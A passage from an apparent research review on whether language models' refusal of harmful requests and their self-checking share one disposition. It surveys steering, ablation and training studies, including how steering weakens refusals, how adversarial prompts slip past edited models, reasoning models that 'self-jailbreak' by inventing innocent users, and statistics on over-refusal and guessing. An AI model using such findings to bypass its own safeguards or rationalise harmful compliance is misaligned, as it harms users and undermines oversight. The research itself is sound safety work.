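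A cleaner reverse test would use errors the model makes when it answers quickly. These would match its usual style, which should avoid the incoherence that human answers caused, and the model would mostly treat them as true. Researchers could train one copy of the model on these errors, mixed with correct answers at a natural rate, and another on corrected versions, then compare both on harmful requests, destructive actions and rechecking. If the copy trained on errors became more harmful as well as less careful, a loss of general carefulness would explain the result better than a malicious character.

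## What happens to one when the other is edited

Fine-tuning on thousands of bad examples can change almost anything about a model. Steering a finished model is a narrower edit, which a developer might use to make the model invent fewer facts or stop refusing harmless requests. If one disposition drives both kinds of caution, steering a model to invent fewer facts should also make it refuse more harmful requests, and steering it to stop refusing harmless ones should make it check itself less. Researchers have measured how edits against false answers affect harm-avoidance, but they have much less evidence on how edits to refusal affect self-checking.

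### Steering towards truthfulness

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, steered Llama 3 8B away from false answers. They found the steering direction by fine-tuning the model on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers, using a small add-on to the weights whose output was limited to one direction. Adding this direction should make the model hallucinate, and subtracting it should make the model more truthful. They steered at several strengths and measured accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions. They also sent the model harmful requests from the AdvBench and StrongReject benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3 to classify whether the replies were unsafe.

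| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe replies on AdvBench | Unsafe replies on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (towards hallucination) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At a strength of −2, safety fell only slightly, but accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. That gain may be due to chance, since accuracy had dipped slightly at −1. Going from −2 to −5 raised accuracy by another 10.5 points and unsafe replies on AdvBench by 72.6 points.

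If harm-avoidance and self-checking shared one disposition, we would expect the opposite. Two established methods for improving truthfulness had the same side effect in this model. One strengthens attention heads associated with true answers, and the other learns a "truthful" direction with an autoencoder.

This result counts as evidence that the two kinds of caution are opposed only if the edit improved self-checking, which it may not have. Many TruthfulQA questions touch on sensitive subjects, so a model can score higher just by answering ones it used to avoid. In an example from the paper, the ordinary model declines a question about race and crime, while the model edited for truthfulness gives crime rates for six groups. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, which would be very unlikely in real statistics. The edited model appears to have become more willing to answer, and it expressed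 no doubt about numbers it had probably invented.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. The unedited model scores 14.4% in this experiment but 34.8% on a multiple-choice version of the benchmark elsewhere in the paper, so accuracy evidently depends heavily on the scoring method.

### Attention heads with two jobs

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the source of the trade-off in the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 of them. They switched off one head at a time and measured how far the log-probability of a wrong answer fell, $I^{\text{wrong}}$, and how far that of the right answer fell, $I^{\text{right}}$. The difference shows which answer the head favours:

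$$C = I^{\text{wrong}} - I^{\text{right}}$$

They call a head with a positive $C$ a hallucination head because it supports the wrong answer. They found refusal heads the same way, by comparing a refusal with a harmful reply. The two sets overlapped in the unedited model, and steering it towards truthfulness weakened both. When they patched out the 20 heads with the clearest overlap, the model complied with many more harmful requests.

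In their account, these heads carry both refusal and false information, so weakening them to reduce error also weakens refusal. This too is the opposite of what a cautiousness disposition would produce, because its heads should favour refusals and correct answers, while the shared heads favour refusals and wrong answers.

The format of the test may have inflated the overlap. In both analyses, the model chose between options labelled A and B, so a head that helps it pick a letter could appear in both lists whatever the subject. The harmful prompts were also limited to 157 on which the steering had already succeeded. The researchers tested removing the 20 heads only on harmful requests, and did not report whether this made the model more truthful or how it compared with removing 20 other heads. The result shows that these heads matter for refusal, but is weaker evidence that they also affect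 truthfulness.

### Did the steering just damage the model?

Strong steering can disrupt a model so much that its safety training stops working, in which case the trade-off would have little to do with truthfulness. This is plausible here because the frequency of unsafe replies hardly changed up to a steering strength of −2 and then jumped. Some of the steered model's replies to harmful requests also begin with garbled phrases such as "I'm't excited to talk about". The stray "'t" could be left over from "I can't", as if the model had started to refuse and the steering had pushed it into an agreeable opening.

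The steering probably did something more specific than break the model. Accuracy rose at every step from −1 to −5, whereas plain damage should have lowered it. The sample replies are also mostly fluent, apart from their openings. Random directions raised compliance much less in *The Rogue Scalpel*, although the models and steering strengths differ. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report fluency or a comparison with random directions for this experiment, and both would be easy to add.

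If the edit pushes the model towards answering, that would explain most of these observations without any link between self-checking and harm-avoidance. Such a push would raise the TruthfulQA score, override refusals and leave the replies fluent. In the study on abstention in Qwen3-4B, subtracting a harm direction had a corresponding effect, making the model answer questions about people who do not exist.

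### Side effects across methods and models

To see whether such side effects are general, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five methods of steering in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered each model to comply with harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and tested it on 17 datasets. They measured entanglement as the typical change on the datasets that the steering did not target:

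$$E=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\left(y'_d-y_d\right)^2}$$

Here $P$ is the set of untargeted datasets, and $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering. Squaring the changes makes an improvement count as much as an equal loss. A high $E$ therefore means that other behaviours changed, not necessarily that the model became less safe.

They then divided the improvement on the target by $E$. For steering against hallucination, this ratio exceeded 1 in only 2 of the 15 combinations of method and model. In the other 13, the untargeted behaviours typically moved further than hallucination did. For Gemma, four of the five methods had negative ratios because they made hallucination worse. By comparison, the two best methods for making models comply with harmful requests had ratios of 4.5 to 9.4. Refusal is much easier to change with a single direction than hallucination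 is, which may be one reason so many more published results concern refusal.

One result resembles the trade-off that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Siu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to stop contradicting texts it had been given, and the test for this includes questions the text cannot answer. The model became more biased, worse at moral judgement and what they call partially jailbroken. This happened even with conditional steering, which adds the steering vector only when a prompt resembles the intended kind. They do not describe the same effect in Gemma or Qwen, so it may be specific to Llama models.

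Even in one model, the side effects depended on how the researchers computed the vector. When they steered Llama against inventing facts, a vector from one method also reduced contradictions of a supplied text, while a vector from another method increased them. A side effect of one vector is therefore weak evidence that two behaviours are linked, unless vectors from other methods also produce it.

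In the reverse experiment, steering the models to comply with harmful requests changed scores on nearly every other dataset except a set of expert-level science questions. The changes do not look like a general loss of care. Llama became much worse at commonsense morality, while Qwen's performance hardly changed. In both models, one of the steering methods reduced "sneaking", in which a model quietly alters the meaning of an opinion it was asked to rephrase.

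Siu and colleagues normally rejected vectors that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled, so much of it comes from crude or excessive steering rather than from anything the behaviours share. They also limited replies to 64 tokens and had the models answer without reasoning, so their results do not show what happens to rechecking.

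### Edits against over-refusal

An editor wants to remove over-refusals, such as declining to translate a violent sentence, while keeping justified refusals. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that the directions for these two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating the direction for justified refusals reduced the rate of those refusals from 68% to 20%, but removed a smaller share of the over-refusals.

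They attribute this to the variety of over-refusals. The direction for refusing harmful requests was much the same across requests, but the direction for over-refusal changed with the task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. Steering each task separately eliminated over-refusal and preserved more of the justified refusals. The evidence comes from one model, and part of the difference may arise because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets.

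An edit can also look precise in ordinary tests and still weaken safety. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé used five methods to reduce over-refusal in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. Besides the intended effect, they checked general abilities, refusal of plainly worded harmful requests, and refusal of the same requests inside adversarial prompts (jailbreaks). In the main comparison, the methods also had to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

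The edited models passed the first two checks in most cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, safety on plain harmful requests started at 97% and changed by between −10 and +1 points, depending on the method. Safety on the adversarial prompts started at 55% and fell by 19 to 30 points, and it fell by 5 to 18 points in the other three models. Goyal and Daumé suggest this happens because adversarial wording moves the activations of a harmful request close to those of harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer these.

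Goyal and Daumé tested general knowledge and arithmetic, and neither changed much except under one method, which damaged Qwen. They did not test whether a model that had become less ready to refuse also became less ready to admit ignorance, which would be the most useful measurement for deciding whether the two behaviors share a disposition. A developer who relied on these checks would not notice if the edited model had started inventing biographies.

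### Can one remove only the harmful part?

An edit cannot change one behaviour and spare the other if both depend on the same mechanism. But if a steering vector meant for one behaviour changes the other through a separate part of the vector, it should be possible to remove that part. Li and Kasneci (2026) tried this in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, which the machine learning conference ICML lists as *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*.

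They began with vectors that made models more corrigible (willing to accept correction), more power-seeking or more self-aware. All of these also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. For each vector $\mathbf{v}$, Li and Kasneci learned a unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{b}}$, removed the component of $\mathbf{v}$ along it and restored the original length:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}}=\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{b}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{b}}^{\top}\mathbf{v}),\qquad \mathbf{v}^{*}=\tilde{\mathbf{v}}\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}{\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{v}}\rVert}$$

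They used gradient descent to choose the $\hat{\mathbf{b}}$ that made the steered model most likely to refuse harmful requests. The model's output on prompts about the trait had to stay close to what the original vector produced, and refusals of harmless prompts could not increase. The next table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the three traits and over both plain requests and six kinds of adversarial prompt.

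| Steering | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector without the learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction undid nearly all the damage, while removing the standard refusal direction undid less than half of it in every model. On average, the cleaned vectors had 105% of the intended effect in Qwen 7B, 88% in Qwen 14B and 113% in Llama. False refusals of prompts that merely sound dangerous were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level. The correction also worked on three kinds of adversarial prompt that Li and Kasneci had left out of training.

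This is good evidence that a vector's effect on safety need not come with its intended effect. It is less clear that Li and Kasneci isolated the cause of the damage. The two Qwen models ended up safer than with no steering, so the cleaned vectors must have added some resistance, which the training rewarded. Without the two constraints, the training produced a vector for Llama that increased refusals of harmless prompts by 50 points and reversed the intended effect. Li and Kasneci describe the removed component as "tightly entangled" with the trait and with appropriate refusal, even though it is separable.

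The learned direction also differed between vectors, with cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 between the directions for different traits. Removing the average of the three directions from a fourth vector, for sycophancy, prevented only about half of the damage in Qwen 7B. An editor would have to learn a new correction for each vector.

In the same study, a vector that only made Qwen 7B's replies shorter raised the success rate of harmful requests by 8 points. This does not show that brevity and harmfulness share a disposition, so a similar rise after steering towards truthfulness should not, by itself, lead to a conclusion about honesty and harm.

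Li and Kasneci did not clean a vector for self-checking. The obvious one to try is the truthfulness direction from Mahmoud and colleagues. If a cleaned version still raised accuracy but no longer led to unsafe replies, the trade-off would have come from the vector and not from the two behaviours. If the gain in accuracy disappeared along with the unsafe replies, it probably came from the model's greater willingness to answer. We would learn more about self-checking from running the same experiment with a confidence or backtracking direction than from either result.

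### Estimating the leakage

An editor can estimate a side effect before running the model. Let $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ be the unit direction to edit, $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ the unit direction for the behaviour to protect, and $c$ the cosine between them. Subtracting $m$ units along $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ shifts the activation along $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ by

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-m\hat{\mathbf{u}})-\hat{\mathbf{w}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}=-mc$$

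To avoid this leakage, one can first make the edit orthogonal to $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{\perp}=\hat{\mathbf{u}}-c\,\hat{\mathbf{w}},\qquad \lVert\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{\perp}\rVert=\sqrt{1-c^{2}}$$

The shortened edit also moves the activation by $m(1-c^2)$ along $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ instead of $m$. Restoring the full shift takes a vector of length $m/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The table applies these formulas to an edit of 10 units, using cosines from studies of refusal.

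| Cosine | Where it comes from | Leakage | Length kept by the orthogonal edit | Length needed for the full shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Safety and knowledge refusal, Aaliyan | 0.5 | 99.9% | 10.0 |
| 0.19 | Harm and knowledge, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* | 1.9 | 98% | 10.2 |
| 0.41 | Justified refusal and over-refusal, Maskey and colleagues | 4.1 | 91% | 11.0 |
| 0.75 | Safety and knowledge refusal, Son and colleagues | 7.5 | 66% | 15.1 |

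The disagreement about the cosine has practical consequences. If the low estimates are right, protecting knowledge refusals while editing safety refusals has almost no downside. At a cosine of 0.75, the orthogonal edit loses a third of its length, and an editor who wants the full shift has to use a vector 1.5 times as long as the original. Longer vectors are more likely to disturb the model in other ways.

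The estimate covers only the edited layer, and it assumes that behaviour changes in proportion to the shift. Mahmoud's results show that the second assumption can be badly wrong. Steering at −2 raised unsafe replies on AdvBench by 1.4 points, so proportional change would give a rate of about 4% at −5, but the measured rate was 74.8%. Refusal behaves more like a threshold, and a leak that seems harmless in a mild test can cross it at a higher strength.

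Reversing the vector should also reverse any effect proportional to $mc$, because it changes the sign of $m$. But in Qwen 7B, adding Li and Kasneci's cleaned vectors lowered the success rate of one kind of adversarial prompt by 19 points on average, and subtracting them lowered it by 32, so an estimate proportional to $mc$ cannot predict both results.

The protected direction may also account for only part of the protected behaviour. In five of the six models in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much it weakened or strengthened safety against one type of adversarial prompt. Yet removing the component along the refusal direction reduced the effects on safety by only 15% to 25% on average in those models.

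The paper gives two explanations, both consistent with Wollschläger and colleagues' findings: refusal depends on several directions, and later layers can recreate the removed component.

Both directions are averages over many prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how well such an average fits by taking its cosine with the activation difference from each pair of examples. If these cosines are low, the average describes few individual prompts well, and the leakage on a particular prompt may be far from $mc$. An editor can calculate the cosines from the same activations that produced the vector.

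### What to test before and after an edit

The geometry cannot replace measuring behaviour, so anyone who edits a model has to test both harm-avoidance and self-checking before and after the edit. Goyal and Daumé's three checks are a good start for harm-avoidance, but self-checking needs separate tests.

| Behaviour | Test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-avoidance | Harmful requests, both plain and adversarial | Refusals and unsafe replies |
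| Harm-avoidance | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Over-refusals |
| Harm-avoidance | Agent tasks with a destructive shortcut | Destructive actions, with and without deliberation |
| Self-checking | Questions about invented people, and obscure questions about famous ones | Admissions of ignorance and invented answers |
| Self-checking | Ordinary factual questions with a request for a confidence rating | Accuracy at each level of confidence |
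| Self-checking | Partly written solutions, some containing a planted error | Errors found, and needless rechecking of sound solutions |

The factual tests should count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. For example, a model might answer 60 questions correctly, get 20 wrong and decline 20. If an edit makes it guess on the 20 it used to decline and it gets 5 of them right, its correct answers rise to 65. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would show an improvement, although the model now makes 35 errors instead of 20 and no longer declines any questions.

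The planted errors show whether rechecking finds real mistakes. They also help distinguish a common disposition from a shared way of declining, provided the edit has not also changed the model's general ability.

Each test needs the controls that Zhang and colleagues used, with several steering strengths and random vectors for comparison. Researchers should also compare vectors from at least two methods, because the side effects in *SteeringSafety* depended heavily on the method. For a reasoning model, repeating the tests with the reasoning switched off would rule out an effect that comes only from longer deliberation.

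The number of prompts limits what such tests can rule out. For a behaviour that occurs about 10% of the time, comparing two separate sets of 100 replies gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. An edit that appears to leave self-checking unchanged on 100 questions could therefore have nearly doubled the rate of invented answers. With 1,000 replies in each set, the margin is under 3 points, and giving both models the same prompts usually narrows it further.

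## How training joins the two or separates them

Editing a finished model shows which behaviours change together in that model, but not whether they must do so in every model. A developer may have linked the two kinds of refusal by teaching both with the same apologetic sentences, or kept them separate by using different data and rewards for each. Researchers can test this by comparing copies of a model from before and after a particular kind of training.

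### Reasoning training as a natural experiment

Reasoning training teaches a model to write out its thinking before it answers. Developers either fine-tune the model on worked solutions or use reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. The resulting models visibly recheck their work. The training data are mostly mathematics, science and code, so any change in refusals or admissions of ignorance is a side effect. If one disposition drove rechecking, refusals and admissions of ignorance, all three should increase together.

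Admissions of ignorance, by contrast, became less common after reasoning training. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, because they lack a key detail, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. They made some of the mathematics questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence. They then compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from: s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B, and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics. When they let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The written reasoning expressed more uncertainty than the final answers.

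Safety refusals fell too. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, sent 313 harmful requests to reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and to the models they were trained from. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. A mostly unhelpful reply counted as harmful if it contained one useful detail, but this low threshold was the same for both groups.

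Only s1.1 32B appears in both studies. It abstained less than the original Qwen model and complied with far more harmful requests, although its developers had optimised it to write "Wait" and criticise its own reasoning. Neither study counted how often it rechecked its work, and they allowed different amounts of reasoning (500 tokens for harmful requests and 4,000 for unanswerable questions). Even so, a single disposition is hard to reconcile with a model that rechecks more but abstains and refuses less. Writing "Wait" may be a habit rather than a sign of care, however, and most rechecking in such models does not follow an error.

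The two failures are similar. When a problem lacks a number it needs, s1.1 often invents one. When a request is harmful, s1.1 often invents an innocent user, such as a security professional testing a shop's defences. In more than 85% of the cases where a model reasoned its way to complying, it had already recognised the request as harmful. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly (2025)* similarly reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain. Both failures would follow if the training had weakened a shared step in which the model declines to answer.

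However, a model's recognition of harm can change as it reasons. Yong and Bach took sentences in which s1.1 7B rationalised a harmful request and regenerated them until they no longer rationalised it. The original sentences lowered the model's harmfulness signal by 2.9 units and raised its compliance signal by 3.1, while the replacements changed each signal by at most 0.2. Steering the harmfulness signal back up restored many refusals.

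Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to s1.1 7B's 1,000 training examples reduced harmful answers from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss in mathematics or science. Yong and Bach did not test the retrained model on unanswerable questions. If it had also started abstaining again on those, that would be good evidence for a shared step.

#### Why guessing pays

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers discourage abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns $r$. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect $p$ from answering and $r$ from abstaining, so answering pays whenever

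$$p>r$$

If $r=0$, even a wild guess is worth making. The public checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model, are consistent with this account. Abstention mostly improved during ordinary fine-tuning and preference training, then fell after reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers. The account applies less directly to s1.1, which learned from worked solutions, though solutions that always end in an answer could also teach a model to guess.

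Reasoning training can preserve abstention if the reward allows for it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewards models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that rewarding efficient reasoning can also help.

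#### Different recipes have different side effects

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of turning chat models into reasoning models. The next table gives averages for each group. Models should decline the questions about events after their training cut-off and answer the harmless moral questions.

| Models | Post-cut-off questions declined | Harmless moral questions refused |
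|---|---|---|
| Original chat models | 24.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 16.7% | 15.8% |
| Distilled from a stronger reasoning model | 8.2% | 32.0% |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning traces | 77.4% | 82.7% |

The reinforcement-learning and distilled models refused more moral questions but declined fewer questions they could not answer, so a general change in how readily they decline cannot explain both results. Among the distilled models, harm-avoidance also weakened on one measure and improved on another. Their safety score on adversarial requests fell from 80% to 20%, but the rate at which they disclosed personal details also fell, from 97% to 50%, when the prompt included examples that encouraged disclosure.

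The refusals in the last row look more like a breakdown than caution. The models declined 74% of questions about 2023, which they should have been able to answer, and got almost none right. On these questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of s1.1 had drifted about 24 times as far from its original model as a distilled model of the same size had, measured by the divergence between output distributions. The row may therefore not contradict AbstentionBench, even though s1.1 32B also learned from reasoning traces.

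Reasoning training does not always make a model much less safe. On a Chinese benchmark, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that DeepSeek R1 declined 67.6% of risky questions, compared with 59.8% for DeepSeek V3, which does not reason before answering. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that models distilled from R1 declined risky questions only one to five percentage points less often than the models they were built from. But in DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), more than 20% of R1's responses were unsafe without added risk controls, compared with about 15% of V3's.

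### Training one kind of refusal also raises the other

Before comparing refusal directions, Son and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on knowledge refusals, safety refusals, or both. Training for safety alone made the models decline more trivia questions: 32% instead of 17% in Llama, 40% instead of 25% in Qwen, and 42% instead of 12% in Gemma. Training for knowledge alone raised refusals of harmful AdvBench requests by 10 to 13 percentage points. A common disposition would explain both effects, but so would a shared way of declining.

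The trivia scores help distinguish the two explanations. A model that had become better at recognising what it doesn't know would mainly stop giving wrong answers, whereas one that had only become more willing to decline would lose right and wrong answers in proportion to how often it used to give each. For each kind of training, the table shows what share of the lost answers had been correct, calculated from the net changes in right and wrong answers.

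| Model | Correct share of answers before training | Correct share of answers lost, safety training | Correct share of answers lost, knowledge training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76% | 96% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 76% | 59% |

After knowledge training, all three models withheld wrong answers more often than chance would predict. After safety training, only Qwen became more selective in this way. Gemma did about as well as chance, and Llama did worse, with nearly all of its lost answers having been right. In Gemma and Llama, safety training therefore increased refusals of trivia without improving self-checking. Some of the lost answers may also reflect damage to general ability, because safety training lowered every model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

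The order of training mattered as well.

| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K (arithmetic) | TriviaQA correct | Harmful AdvBench requests refused | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 62.9% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Llama, knowledge then safety | 61.8% | 66.6% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 15.2% |
| Llama, safety then knowledge | 46.6% | 35.3% | 42.2% | 95.4% | 74.8% |
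| Qwen, original | 69.0% | 62.6% | 45.3% | 12.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen, knowledge then safety | 70.5% | 70.1% | 44.8% | 64.4% | 18.2% |
| Qwen, safety then knowledge | 61.5% | 60.2% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemma, original | 71.2% | 47.6% | 68.2% | 57.1% | 82.8% |
| Gemma, knowledge then safety | 69.6% | 51.8% | 67.5% | 72.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemma, safety then knowledge | 60.3% | 45.3% | 43.6% | 91.5% | 84.2% |

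Knowledge training followed by safety training largely preserved general ability and correct answers. The reverse order produced more refusals of harmful requests but also many more over-refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training first suppresses answering in general, and knowledge training then suppresses it further.

Another explanation is that the best order may be the one that ends with examples of when to answer. The safety data include such examples, which teach models to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Llama, knowledge training alone raised refusals of harmless requests to 59.6%, and safety training afterwards lowered them to 15.2%. After safety training alone the rate was 12.4%, and knowledge training afterwards raised it to 74.8%. Adding such examples to the knowledge data and repeating both orders would test this explanation.

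The AdvBench rates need some care, because the original Llama refused only 21% of those requests but every unsafe XSTest prompt.

### Protecting refusals during other training

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to an overlap they found between the attention heads involved in refusal and those involved in hallucination. They use the same overlap to explain the truthfulness trade-off. To prevent the weakening, they keep training from changing refusal features.

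They first find the attention heads that appear in both groups and pass the heads' activations through a sparse autoencoder. They discard features associated with hallucination and use the remaining refusal features to define a subspace $S$. At each training step, they remove the part of the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ that lies in $S$:

$$\mathbf{g}^{\perp}=\mathbf{g}-\Pi_S(\mathbf{g})$$

Here $\Pi_S(\mathbf{g})$ is the projection of the gradient onto the subspace $S$, and the update can still change everything outside $S$. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions with and without this protection, then repeated the training with 10% harmful examples mixed in. The ordinary method in the table is LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights.

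| Fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B | Commonsense accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe replies on AdvBench | Unsafe replies after training with harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.8% | 0.8% | Not applicable |
| Ordinary LoRA | 80.8% | 33.2% | 2.9% | 55.2% |
| With refusal subspace protected | 82.7% | 36.5% | 0.6% | 4.0% |

The protected model learned the task without becoming less safe or less truthful, so the trade-off is avoidable in this setting. Its gains over the original model in safety and truthfulness are too small to mean much. The method used 200 harmful prompts that ordinary LoRA did not, but a rival method given the same prompts still produced unsafe replies 14% of the time. A stronger test of the explanation would protect a random subspace of equal size. The experiment doesn't show whether the protected model admits ignorance more or less often, because it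 used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

#### Adding a bad trait during training

Preventative steering protects a model from learning an unwanted trait, such as hallucination, by adding the vector for that trait to the activations during fine-tuning. Since the vector already pushes the model towards the trait, fine-tuning puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. Developers remove the vector before using the model. This method, which comes from the work on persona vectors, preserves general knowledge well, but its original evaluations did not cover refusals.

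In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured those side effects by fine-tuning three models on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. The table gives the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Hallucination data, no steering | Hallucination data, strength 3 | Sycophancy data, no steering | Sycophancy data, strength 3 |
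|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

Steering with the hallucination vector made all three models much safer. The results for the sycophancy vector have no clear direction. With it, Llama became slightly less safe on this benchmark but complied with fewer unsafe requests on XSTest. Both Qwen models became safer on this benchmark but complied with more unsafe requests on XSTest, where the 14-billion-parameter model's compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

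The hallucination results are weaker evidence for a common disposition than they appear, because hallucination itself hardly fell. Most of the improvement in safety came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score remained above 96% in every model. At strength 3, it was still 95% in Llama, 77% in Qwen 7B and 70% in Qwen 14B. The vector must have protected refusals in some way other than by making the models hallucinate less.

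Tang and colleagues suggest that steering mostly counteracted damage from the hallucination data, which had left the models much less safe than the sycophancy data had. This could also explain why the result is the opposite of the truthfulness trade-off, in which pushing a model away from hallucination made it less safe. That model was safe to begin with, whereas fine-tuning had already damaged the refusals of the models Tang and colleagues steered. The audit used single training runs and did not compare the trait vectors with random ones, so it cannot show whether the protection was specific to hallucination.

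### Reasons instead of refusal phrases

If the two kinds of caution share only a way of declining, the standard apology in safety data may help create the connection. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied how this apology affects over-refusal. They split responses to harmful requests into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains the danger. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples whose responses contained the statement, the rationale or both.

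The Llama 3.1 8B model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The version trained only on rationales gave instructions for the balloon but still warned against blowing up a house. It answered 71% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 39% for the model trained on both parts. Both models complied with 2% of harmful requests on AdvBench, but on a second benchmark the rationale-only model complied with 6%, compared with 2% for the other. Training on rationales that named the particular danger raised the share of harmless XSTest questions answered to 80%, and the model complied with 4% and 5% of harmful requests on the two benchmarks.

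The refusal phrase therefore led models to refuse harmless requests that contained alarming words. It might also lead safety-trained models to refuse trivia questions, but Kim and Kim did not test whether models admitted ignorance. Repeating Son and colleagues' comparison on models trained with and without the phrase would show whether the overlap between safety and knowledge refusals depends on the phrase.

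How a model is trained to refuse also changes how it represents refusal internally. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse in three ways: by imitating refusals, by imitating refusals preceded by reasoning, or by learning to prefer good responses to bad ones. In every model, the refusal directions from plain imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than to the direction from imitation with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the reasoning direction also built up gradually across the layers, while the other two peaked in the middle. The two imitation methods used matched prompts, but the preference data did not fully match theirs. In Gemma, adding reasoning to imitation reduced over-refusals from 36% to 0.8% and successful harmful requests on StrongReject from 31% to 8%.

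The cosine similarity between the directions for safety and knowledge refusals may therefore reflect a developer's training method as much as anything basic about language models. But Du and Hu found that the directions for impossible questions and harmful requests were already nearly separate in base models, so training is not the whole explanation.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) trains models on safety reasoning they generated themselves. This reduced Qwen3 4B's harmful responses on HarmBench from 38% to 10% and raised its average reasoning accuracy from 74% to 77%. By contrast, training a smaller Qwen model to refuse immediately made it refuse 84% of harmless XSTest prompts.

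In *Self-Guard*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar benefit without training. They added text before and after each request reminding the model to behave responsibly, and computed the average change this reminder caused in the model's activations on harmful prompts. They then kept the reminder and added this change as a steering vector, to strengthen the model's reflection on safety. In Qwen3 4B, the success rate of harmful HarmBench requests fell from 41% to 12% with the reminder alone and to 5% with both. General abilities stayed about the same.

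These methods show that reflecting on harm can make a model safer. They are weak evidence that checking for harm and checking for errors share a cause, because neither result measures how often the models noticed their own mistakes. ThinkSafe's gain in accuracy suggests a shared cause, but practice at writing reasoning could also have produced it.

### A careful character or separate training data?

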